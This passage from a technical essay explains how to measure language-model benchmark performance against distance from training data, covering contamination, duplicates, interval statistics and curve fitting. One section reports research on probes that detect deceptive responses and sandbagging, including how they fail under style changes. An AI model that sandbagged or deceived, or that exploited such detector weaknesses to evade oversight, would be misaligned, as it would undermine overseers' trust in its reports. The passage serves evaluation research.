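Recent items may also be harder. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found lower scores on its 56 newest puzzles, but some of the models that scored lower had cutoffs as late as June 2026, so the puzzles fell within the period their training covered. With 56 puzzles, the standard error of each drop was about 8 points, and only the three largest drops were more than twice that. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents try to rediscover published findings, compared tasks of similar difficulty and found no consistent advantage for those from before the cutoff. Its margins of error were as wide as 23 points.

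Comparing programming languages gives somewhat better evidence of exposure. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java problems released before its cutoff but only 32.8% of those released after it. Its success rate also fell in Scala, from 35.8% to 21.6%, but stayed low and steady in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the later problems were simply harder, we would expect some decline in all four languages, although scores that are already low have less room to fall.

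Zhang and colleagues tested language models on two kinds of question drawn from the same collection of mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. For the first, they had a language model, o4-mini, write 1,643 multi-step questions based on theorems in the papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. For the second, the researchers blanked out important terms in the papers' abstracts and asked three models to fill them in. All three scored lower on the later papers, by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

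Those drops are small. The test used 400 papers with five blanks each, and if half the papers came from each side of the cutoff, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. Three other models, tested on abstracts from an earlier collection, had larger drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also had o4-mini rewrite 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on later problems in their original form, but showed no clear decline on the rewritten ones. Rewriting doesn't always remove the decline. On multiple-choice questions about news events, GPT-4o-mini's score still dropped by 5.0 points after rewriting, compared with 7.6 points before.

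An experiment with OLMo 2 helps explain why the form of the question matters. The researchers chose 40 papers known to be in its training data and wrote one question of each form per paper. For every question, they ranked 10,000 training documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each document affected the probability of a given answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the multi-step ones. A flat score across the cutoff may therefore result from questions that are too far from the source's wording for training on it to help, so it doesn't show that the model never trained on the source.

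A release date also doesn't show how close a later item is to earlier ones. Runs N' Poses showed, for proteins, that many items from after a cutoff have close relatives from before it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* makes the same objection to programming benchmarks that use only recent problems, because without the training data we can't tell how far each problem is from it.

### Counting words in an open corpus

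A second proxy is how often the words in a test item occur in a public corpus. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for GPT-J, an early open model, by counting every number in its training data. They then compared its accuracy on sums with common and rare numbers:

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

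For multiplication with two worked examples in the prompt, the gap between common and rare numbers was 77.6 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so the gap partly reflects a difference in difficulty.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) proposed a related measure, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of internet text, and predicted that it would affect accuracy even on tasks with a fixed procedure. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested this on OpenAI's o1. When o1 decoded messages in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 47% for the least probable answers and 92% for the most probable.

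More recently, researchers have changed the frequencies to test whether they cause the effect. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with worked comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. At many points during training, they counted how often each country's name had occurred so far and checked which features predicted the model's answers. The models tended to choose the more frequent name at first, then whichever name came first or whichever came last, and only later the correct one.

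When Chan and colleagues evened out the frequencies of the names, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. In the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, the phases came in the same order, although some were missing for some tasks and model sizes. In the small models, the preference faded but never disappeared.

A model can still answer a question wrongly when the question's words are common in the training data. The OLMo 2 corpus mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that chooses the more frequent name will wrongly say that France is larger than Brazil. A count of the question's words would place this question very close to the training data.

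A model can also appear to know countries' areas when it is only picking the name that appears more often. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between the logarithms of area and frequency is 0.62), so this strategy will often identify the larger of two countries.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare the words of a whole benchmark with those of a whole corpus:

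cross-entropy = −(q₁ log₂ p₁ + q₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here q₁ is the first word's share of the benchmark and p₁ is its share of the corpus. The cross-entropy is lower when the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. Suppose a benchmark consists of two words used equally often. If each makes up 1/1,024 of a corpus, the cross-entropy is 10 bits. If their shares of a second corpus are 1/256 and 1/16,384, it is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 14 = 11 bits, so the first corpus is closer to the benchmark.

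Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on four corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, models did better when their corpus had a lower cross-entropy. The corpora also differ in quality and subject matter, so the researchers ran a second experiment within each of two corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They ranked the documents in each corpus by how well their words matched those in seven benchmarks, kept the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and trained models on the same amount of text from each selection.

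With DCLM, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each one-bit fall in cross-entropy, with a correlation of −0.997 across the five selections. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. These results are good evidence that a closer match between training and test data improves performance, because the test items and the amount of training text stayed the same. However, the selection may have worked by favouring documents on similar subjects rather than by matching individual words.

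The measure gives one number for a whole benchmark, so it can't sort the benchmark's items. It also ignores word order. Shuffling the words in every training document would leave the cross-entropy unchanged, although a model trained on the shuffled documents would learn very little about language.

To use counts with a closed model, researchers must assume that its training corpus resembles an open one. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) applied counts from Dolma, an open corpus used to train OLMo, to Llama and Qwen models, whose overlap with Dolma is unknown. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) instead trained a program to estimate from a model's internal representations how often a term occurred in its training data, then applied the program to a second model without using any of that model's counts. This could help with models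 whose weights are public, but not with those available only through a company's website or software interface.

### Searching for exact copies

Researchers can also search a corpus for the text of each test item. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of internet text for this purpose. They take every 50-character stretch of the test item that begins at the start of a word, and calculate the share that occur somewhere in the corpus. They call an item "dirty" if the share is at least 80%, "suspicious" if it is between 20% and 80%, and "clean" if it is below 20%.

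The table shows the percentage of dirty items. The Pile and DCLM are open training corpora, and the last two columns are separate web crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
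| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programs) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some of these overlaps are large. In DCLM, about 83% of the dirty items appeared with their correct answers in the benchmark's own format. But the rate for SQuAD was 2.7% in one crawl and 33.0% in the other, so the overlap with an open corpus may be a poor guide to the overlap with an undisclosed one. Developers also try to remove copies of test items before training, which a search of the raw web doesn't reflect.

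An exact search can also misclassify individual items. A very short question such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" can look dirty by coincidence, because the same words occur in unrelated text. A copied question can count as clean if every fifth word has been changed, because a stretch of 50 characters contains about eight words and no full stretch will match. The altered copy may still be just as useful for training.

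### Near-duplicates in meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for "semantic duplicates", training items that match a test item in content but not in wording. A training item counts as one if it states the same task as the test item, states a broader task that includes it, or supplies the idea needed to solve it.

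They searched the training data of OLMo 3 in four steps:

1. Convert each test item and training item into an embedding. They covered all of the fine-tuning data but only a 1% sample of the pretraining data.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair and keep the top 0.1% for each test item.
3. Take 100 of these matches from each of the five training datasets and have a language model judge whether they are duplicates.
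4. Have a stronger model check the pairs that the first one accepted.

Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems they took from the contest site Codeforces. Xu and colleagues had found exact copies of at most 1.4% of the MBPP problems. The gap is probably too large to be explained by the different corpora the two studies searched. Spiesberger and colleagues also tried several standard methods for removing test items from training data, and none caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

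One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The training data contain a function that does the same thing with different code and a different description. Suppose someone writes a new problem tomorrow about listing all the tools in a warehouse where boxes contain tools and smaller boxes. This problem would postdate every current model's training cutoff, but the function in the training data would still solve it if each box is represented as a list.

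Only 60–85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so embedding similarity alone would have mislabelled many of them. According to the researchers' labels, the first judge missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs and 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs in which one task forms part of the other. Because of these misses, and because the search covered so little of the pretraining data, the true rates are probably higher than reported.

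Easier Codeforces problems were also more likely to have duplicates, so a model might do better on problems with duplicates because those problems are easier. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they added the duplicates themselves.

### What a private test set guarantees

Some organisations keep their test items secret so that developers can't train on them. If nobody leaks the items, this keeps those exact items out of the training data, but the data may still contain similar ones.

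Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much training on similar items helps a model solve the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as long stories. A program generated each story from a tree of facts and clues, and the model has to identify the murderer. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 on versions of half the mysteries, then tested it on the originals of both halves. In the table, TrueDetective is a separate collection of mysteries used as a control, and all figures are percentages.

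| Fine-tuning data | Half used for training | Withheld half | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Same facts, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New facts about the innocent suspect, new story | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar embeddings, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |

Accuracy on the withheld half of the mysteries rose by about 20 points, as much as on the half used for training. If the withheld mysteries had been a private test set, its owner would have seen the same rise even though none of the test items had leaked. Accuracy was the same whether the training stories were exact copies or variants, so the curve of performance against distance from the training data is flat over this range.

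The control suggests that the fine-tuned model didn't get better at mysteries in general, but the evidence is weak because guessing gives about 24% on TrueDetective. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuned model may have learned a method from them that suits how MuSR constructs its mysteries.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed the duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data. For MBPP, about 40% of the top 0.1% of matches had been duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training items. They used the same rate for MuSR, with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries among 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the withheld half was 10 to 11 points higher than without duplicates for OLMo 3 and two Qwen models. For OLMo 3, more than half of that difference arose because the model trained without duplicates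 got worse.

The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the withheld half by 7 points, while exact copies raised it by 2. The semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so what the model learned wasn't specific to MBPP. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates hardly raised accuracy, and one kind lowered it. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, so many of the "withheld" puzzles weren't new to the model. Its developers have since fixed this error.

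In the blog post *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 argues that a developer now needs only a description of a benchmark to produce training data aimed at it. If so, even a private and recent test set could be close to the training data. The MuSR results make this plausible, although those duplicates came from the actual test items, not from a description.

### Distance from the fine-tuning data

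A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may know nothing about the pretraining corpus, but it has all its own fine-tuning examples. It can therefore measure the distance from each test item to the nearest fine-tuning example without a proxy.

Distance from the fine-tuning data can support claims about what the fine-tuning changed. For example, an insurer might fine-tune a model on answered questions about its policies, then test it on new questions at two distances from those examples.

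| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near questions | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| Far questions | 70% | 72% | 2 points |

The insurer can conclude that fine-tuning helped a lot with near questions and hardly at all with far ones. This doesn't show that the model answers 72% of unfamiliar questions correctly, because the far questions may be close to something in the pretraining corpus. The model's high score on them before fine-tuning suggests that many are. *The Generalization Spectrum* subtracts the base model's score for this reason.

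Spiesberger and colleagues could include the Qwen models, whose pretraining data are undisclosed, because they fine-tuned two copies of the same starting model, one with duplicates and one without. Earlier exposure therefore couldn't by itself explain the difference between the copies.

Pretraining can still affect how well a model generalises beyond its fine-tuning data. A model pretrained on a lot of Welsh text may apply what it learns from English examples to Welsh questions, while another may not. A curve of performance against distance from the fine-tuning set therefore describes one pretrained model and might look different for another. The SPECTRA study found signs of this effect in protein models, which did better on tasks with more related proteins in the pretraining data.

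### Deception detectors and safety training

People who build deception detectors know the relevant training set. Many of these detectors are probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. Researchers train a probe on examples of honest and deceptive responses and hope it will also recognise deception in other situations.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on one source dataset and tested them on three others. Two involve insider trading, and the third involves sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The researchers also trained a probe on each target's own data to see how well detection could work there. The scores are AUROCs.

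| Target | Probe trained on the source | Probe trained on the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.936 | 0.062 |
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.950 | 0.244 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.263 |

The last column partly separates distance from difficulty. Sandbagging is the hardest target even for a probe trained on it, but that explains only a small part of the source probe's low score there. Difficulty can't explain why the source probe does much worse on Insider Trading Report than on Insider Trading Confirm, because Insider Trading Report is the easiest of the three for a probe trained on its own data.

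These scores don't form a performance-distance curve, because the targets are identified only by name. Plotting one would require measuring how far each target is from the source data, for example by the kind of lie involved or the wording of the prompts.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on standard benchmarks but became unreliable when the data changed, including when the responses were in a different style. Kumar tested eight style changes. On two of the models, probes trained on responses in varied styles had average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that were not in their training data.

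The recovery suggests that the original probes failed because their training data were too narrow. But an "unseen" style may still be close to one in the training data. The results compare standard data with changed data, and familiar styles with unfamiliar ones, but they do not rank the eight styles by distance from the training data.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, is also a form of fine-tuning. The model's developers could therefore measure how far each test request is from the nearest request in the safety training data, and compare how often the model refuses at each distance before and after that training. They would also need to test harmless requests at each distance, because a model that refuses everything unfamiliar would score perfectly on distant dangerous requests even if it couldn't tell them from harmless ones.

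## Drawing and reporting the curve

Anyone who has a model's training data, or at least its fine-tuning data, can draw a performance-distance curve for it. The calculations are simple, but an evaluator who chooses the distance measure or the bands after seeing the results can easily create a slope or hide one. This order of work prevents that:

1. Choose the representation and the distance rule, and write them down before looking at any of the model's answers.
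2. Compute every test item's distance from the training data, and store it with the item.
3. Choose the bands and count the items in each.
4. Score the model's answers, and plot the score for each band with an interval and the number of items.
5. Add reference lines, such as the score from guessing.
6. Mark the distance of the farthest test item, and end the curve there.

Evaluators can adjust the bands freely in step 3, because the distances don't reveal which answers were right.

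### An example with 400 items

Suppose a model answers 400 questions, each with five possible answers, and gets 295 right, for an overall score of 73.75%. The evaluator measures each question's distance from the training data on a scale from 0 to 1, fixed in one of the ways described earlier, and divides the scale into five bands of equal width.

| Distance | Items | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
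|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 160 | 144 | 90% | 84–94% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 110 | 88 | 80% | 72–86% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 | 42 | 60% | 48–71% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 26–55% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 11–47% |

The intervals come from a method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a share p of n items, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If we drew many test sets from the same source, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. In the nearest band the limits are (0.912 ± 0.048)/1.024, or 84% and 94%. In the farthest they are (0.346 ± 0.213)/1.192, or 11% and 47%.

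The more common interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is simpler but fails in bands with few items. If the model got one of the 20 farthest items right, this interval would run from −5% to 15%. If it got none right, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the model could never succeed. Wilson's interval for no successes runs from 0% to 16%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, recommends Wilson's method for almost any sample size.

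Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They simulated 80,000 test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items from models whose accuracy they had set. Even with 100 items, the simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws items at random from the test set, were also too narrow. Wilson's intervals performed well at every size, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

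All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the 20 farthest questions come from four documents, with five questions on each, and results within a document are correlated at 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, leaving the equivalent of about seven independent questions. The interval then runs from about 6% to 62%. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues got reliable intervals only from a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups.

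### Equal widths or equal counts

The evaluator could instead put 80 items in each band. If the items and errors are spread evenly within each original band, the accuracies become 90%, 90%, 80%, 67.5% and 41%. The last band now runs from 0.54 to 1, and its interval narrows to 31–52%. The drawback is that the lowest point on the curve rises from 25% to 41%, because the 20 farthest items share a band with 60 nearer ones.

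Equal-width bands show the far end at its true position but with few items. Equal-count bands give confidence intervals of similar width, but they do so by stretching the last band over a wide range of distances. Their edges also depend on the test set, so curves from two test sets would have different bands. Fixed edges are therefore better for comparisons, and an evaluator can merge bands that hold too few items. The Runs N' Poses bands on Polaris are a compromise of this kind, wider at both ends of the scale than in the middle.

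The number of bands also affects the curve. *Cumulative differences between paired samples* (Kloumann, Korevaar and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of responses along an ordered scale, using artificial data with a known true pattern. With 4,000 pairs, 10 bands smoothed over real changes and 100 bands were much noisier. Neither equal-width bands nor bands with equal noise solved the problem. Publishing each item's distance and result lets readers redraw the curve with other bands.

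### Fitting a smooth curve

A smooth fit avoids band edges, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer changes in a straight line with distance d:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·d

If we place each of the 400 items at the middle of its band, the best fit has a = 2.63 and b = −4.30. Each extra 0.1 of distance cuts the odds by about 35%. The fitted accuracies are 90%, 79%, 62%, 41% and 22%, all close to the observed ones. At a distance of 0.9, the interval around the fitted curve is 14–34%, compared with 11–47% for the farthest band alone. The fitted interval is narrower because it uses all 400 items, but it is only right if the straight-line assumption holds at the far end, where there are few items to test it.

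The fitted curve also extends beyond the data. At a distance of 1.5 it gives an accuracy of 2%, although no item is that far away and guessing among five answers would score 20%. For multiple-choice questions, the formula needs a floor at the guessing rate.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never rises with distance. Where a band scores higher than the one before it, the method merges the two and repeats this until no rises remain. The five accuracies above already fall at every step, so isotonic regression would leave them unchanged. If the model had instead got 10 of the 20 farthest items right, the last two bands would have scored 40% and 50%, and the method would have replaced both with 26/60, or 43%. That is sensible if the rise is noise. But the curve is supposed to test whether accuracy falls steadily, so a report should show the raw points alongside any isotonic fit.

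A third method slides a window along the distance scale and computes the error inside it. *errorProfiles*, by Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher, documents software that does this with the dissimilarity index as the distance. The software averages the cross-validation errors in each window, then fits either a straight line or a smooth curve with a constrained shape. The fit gives an expected error for any new location from that location's index.

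The default window size of five may be enough for a measurement such as the number of plant species, but the share of correct answers among five items has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. With 40 items, the standard error is at most 8 points. Neighbouring windows also share most of their items, so a chance run of errors can look like a broad dip.

Ordinary cross-validation produces few test items that are far from the training data. The software can therefore retrain the model with folds made from clusters of similar training points, from three large clusters down to single points. Holding out a large cluster creates test items far from the remaining data, but it also shrinks the training set, as happens with SPECTRA. With three equal clusters, each model trains on only two-thirds of the data.

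### Where the curve should stop

The 400 items don't measure accuracy at distances above 1. The evaluator can find out how much this matters by measuring the distances of items from actual use. Suppose 12% of them lie beyond the farthest test item, and the curve predicts an average accuracy of 60% on the other 88%. The overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.88 × 60 = 52.8%, if the model fails on every item beyond the curve, to 64.8%, if it gets them all right. Reporting this range is better than extending the curve by eye.

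A limit set at the farthest item can be misleading if that item is isolated. In their preprint, Meyer and Pebesma tried six percentiles of the cross-validation distances as limits. They chose the 95th because the error inside it matched the cross-validation error most closely, with an average difference of 0.002 across their simulated maps. The published version of their paper sets the limit at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, according to *waywiser* (2023), which describes another software package for spatial models. If those percentiles were 0.1 and 0.3, the limit would be 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Both rules are conventions, so the report should name the one it uses.

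### Guessing and copying

The guessing rate of 20% changes how we read the far end of the example. The fourth band's interval of 26–55% lies above that rate, so the model does better than guessing on those items. In the fifth band, 20% is well inside the interval, so the model may be guessing.

A lookup program that copies the answer of the training item nearest to each test item gives a more informative reference line. The program should use the same representation and distance rule as the horizontal axis. Suppose it scores as follows on the 400 items.

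| Distance | Model | Lookup | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

The model scores highest in the nearest band, but copying does almost as well there. The model's lead over copying is largest at an intermediate distance, where its accuracy is only 60%. Škrinjar and colleagues found a similar pattern close to the training data when they copied ligand poses from the most similar training complex.

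The lookup line also avoids the circularity in the rule that Fernández-Díaz and colleagues use to choose a similarity function, because the lookup program doesn't depend on the tested model. If the lookup program's accuracy falls with distance while the model's stays level, the distance is relevant to the task and the model generalises across it. If both stay level, the distance probably has little to do with the answers.

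In some tasks, such as writing programs or essays, an answer to one problem rarely suits another, so there is usually no training answer to copy. For a fine-tuned model, the score before fine-tuning is a more useful reference line on these tasks.

### Sorting the same items in two ways

The arithmetic programs in an earlier section gave a flat result under one representation and a clear drop under another, so it is worth plotting curves under two representations. Suppose the distances in the example compare the wording of questions, and the evaluator also measures how far each question's method of solution is from those in the training data. If the first two bands count as "near" in wording, the 400 items might divide like this.

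| | Near in method | Far in method | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near in wording | 207 of 230 (90%) | 25 of 40 (63%) | 232 of 270 (86%) |
| Far in wording | 42 of 60 (70%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 63 of 130 (48%) |
| All | 249 of 290 (86%) | 46 of 110 (42%) | 295 of 400 (74%) |

The two curves would look similar, with accuracy falling from 86% to 48% in one and from 86% to 42% in the other. But the two distance measures classify 100 of the items differently, and the model does by far the worst on the 70 items that are distant in both wording and method. If accuracy had been the same in both rows of each column, the drop in accuracy with distance in wording would have been due only to differences in method.

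Showing two curves also makes it harder for the evaluator to report only the more flattering one. This works best when the curves use different kinds of representation, such as wording and method. Two embeddings from similar language models would probably give similar distances even if neither captured anything relevant.

### Separating distance from difficulty

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy items and 40% of hard items right at every distance. Of 100 near items, 80 are easy, and of 100 far items, 20 are easy.

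| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Far | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The raw curve falls from 80% to 50% although distance has no effect. Drawing separate curves for easy and hard items (stratifying) gives flat lines at 90% and 40%. The evaluator can combine these into a single corrected curve by weighting the two groups the same way at every distance. With equal weights, accuracy is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65% at both ends.

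Regression does the same when there are too many levels of difficulty to draw separately. If we code far items as d = 1 and near items as d = 0, logistic regression on distance alone gives b = −1.39. Adding a term for difficulty,

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·d + c·h

with h = 1 for hard items and 0 for easy ones, gives a = 2.20, b = 0 and c = −2.60. The effect that the first regression credited to distance has moved entirely to difficulty.

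The correction depends on accurate difficulty ratings. Suppose 20% of the items have the wrong rating. The near items marked easy then consist of 64 easy and 4 hard ones, and the model gets 87% of them right. The far items marked easy consist of 16 easy and 16 hard ones, and the model gets 65% right. Among items marked hard, accuracy falls from 65% to 43%. Stratifying by these ratings therefore leaves a false drop of 22 points at each level, compared with 30 before the correction. If the ratings are rough, a slope that remains after the correction is weak evidence that distance affects accuracy.

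An evaluator can also overcorrect for difficulty. If the difficulty ratings come from the failure rates of other models trained on similar data, distant items will get high ratings because they are distant, and the correction will remove a real effect of distance. Better ratings come from people who took the same test, or from a method that didn't learn from the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues used the docking program Glide as such a method.

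Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a more general way to divide up a fall in performance. One of their models predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% of the time in Maryland. They split such a drop into three parts:

- Maryland may have more people of a kind that the model had seen often in West Virginia but found hard to predict.
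- People with the same recorded features may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland.
- Maryland may have people of a kind that was rare or absent in West Virginia, and the model may do badly on them.

To separate these parts, they reweight the data from both states to match a shared mix of the kinds of people common in both. If a kind of person makes up a share p of one state and q of the other, its share of that mix is proportional to pq/(p + q).

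The method works for any grouping of items, so we can group them by difficulty and treat near items as the first "state" and far items as the second. In this example, easy items make up 80% of the near set (p = 0.8) and 20% of the far set (q = 0.2), the rest of each set is hard, and the shared mix is half easy and half hard. The near items have an error rate of 20%, which rises to 35% when we reweight them to the shared mix. The far items have an error rate of 35% under the shared mix and 50% under their own. The 30-point rise in error from near to far therefore splits into 15, 0 and 15 points, and the 0 is the part that difficulty doesn't explain.

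If every item far from the training data is hard and every near item is easy, no correction can separate the effect of distance on performance from the effect of difficulty. The evaluator then has to find easy items that are far from the training data, or retrain the model on data closer to the hard items.

### What one number leaves out

Readers often want a single figure, usually the area under the curve. SPECTRA and AU-GOOD both define one, with different weights. Like the averages in the first section, an area can be the same for very different curves. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, putting the matching solved problem in the prompt changed the model's scores at the four levels beyond the seed by +33, +35, −7 and −12 points. Reinforcement learning, stopped when the model could solve about half of the seeds, changed them by +25, +6, +10 and +9. Zhang and colleagues summarise each profile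 by the average of the four changes, which is about 12 points in both cases (their table gives 10 for the first), even though the first method made the model worse on distant problems and the second didn't.

If the mix of distances in deployment is known, weighting by it, as AU-GOOD does, is easier to defend. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* describes a way to build the mix into cross-validation instead, by choosing folds so that the distances from held-out points to the remaining training data match those expected in deployment. In an example that maps the number of plant species across South America, the typical error was 24.2 species with random folds and 33.3 with matched folds.

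The choice of folds also affected which of two models looked better. A model with all 11 climate and terrain variables had slightly lower error than one with 5 variables under random folds (24.2 against 24.3), but higher error under matched folds (33.3 against 32.0). The developers had picked the 5 variables to minimise error on the matched folds, so part of the smaller model's advantage there may come from that selection.

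### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose the model that got 295 of the 400 items right has a new version with the same score. The table shows how the two versions differ. "Only old" counts the items that only the old version got right.

| Distance | Items | Old correct | New correct | Only old | Only new | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 160 | 144 | 132 | 20 | 8 | −7.5 points |
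| 0.2 to 0.4 | 110 | 88 | 84 | 14 | 10 | −3.6 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 | 42 | 45 | 8 | 11 | +4.3 points |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 16 | 23 | 3 | 10 | +17.5 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 7 | +30.0 points |

The curves cross at a distance of about 0.4. The single scores are equal, but a plain average of the five bands is higher for the new version (67% against 59%), because it gives the 20 farthest items as much weight as the 160 nearest. As with models A and B in the first section, the better choice depends on the deployment mix, so a report on crossing curves should give the distance at which they cross and the mixes for which each model is better.

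Before relying on the crossing, the evaluator should check that it isn't chance. Both versions answered the same items, so the comparison should keep their answers together. Paired resampling does this in three steps:

1. Draw 400 items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and take both versions' results for each item drawn.
2. Compute the difference between the versions in each band.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

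An item that is hard for both versions then affects both scores in the same draw, so the difference between them is usually less noisy than two separate intervals would suggest.

In the farthest band, bootstrap resampling puts the new version's lead between about 5 and 55 points, which excludes zero. But Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples, including for paired comparisons, so an exact test is safer here. The versions disagree on only eight items, and the new one is right on seven of them. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1, in either direction, would happen 18 times in 256, or 7% of the time. The 30-point lead is therefore suggestive but could still be luck.

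Testing the five bands separately at the 5% level also creates a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. A better approach is to name one main comparison in advance, such as the nearest band against the last two combined. The new version is 7.5 points behind in the nearest band and 21.7 points ahead in the last two. The difference between the versions therefore changes by 29 points, with a standard error of about 8, so they almost certainly respond differently to distance, even if the exact distance at which their curves cross is uncertain.

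Fernández-Díaz and colleagues compare their curves with a different test, which ranks the differences between two models across the similarity thresholds. The test doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed, but it treats each threshold as separate evidence, even though neighbouring test sets share many items. Resampling the items avoids this problem.

Kloumann and colleagues use a running total instead of bands. They put the items in order and add up the differences between two models' results, dividing by the total number of items. The running total rises where one model is ahead and falls where the other is. The gap between its highest and lowest points, called the Kuiper metric, can be large even if the average difference is zero.

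In the example, the old version's running lead is 3.0 points after the first band and 4.0 after the second, then falls to 3.25, 1.5 and finally 0, so the gap is at least 4 points. Two equally good versions that disagreed on as many items would show a gap of about 3.8 points on average. This measure shows nothing unusual because it gives every item the same weight, and the new version's lead is concentrated in the 60 farthest items. The running total is a good way to find differences without choosing bands, but a planned comparison of near and far items is more sensitive when there are few distant items.

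### A reporting checklist

A report of a performance-distance curve should include:

- the training data that the distances refer to, such as the fine-tuning set only
- the representation, the distance rule and the date the evaluator fixed them
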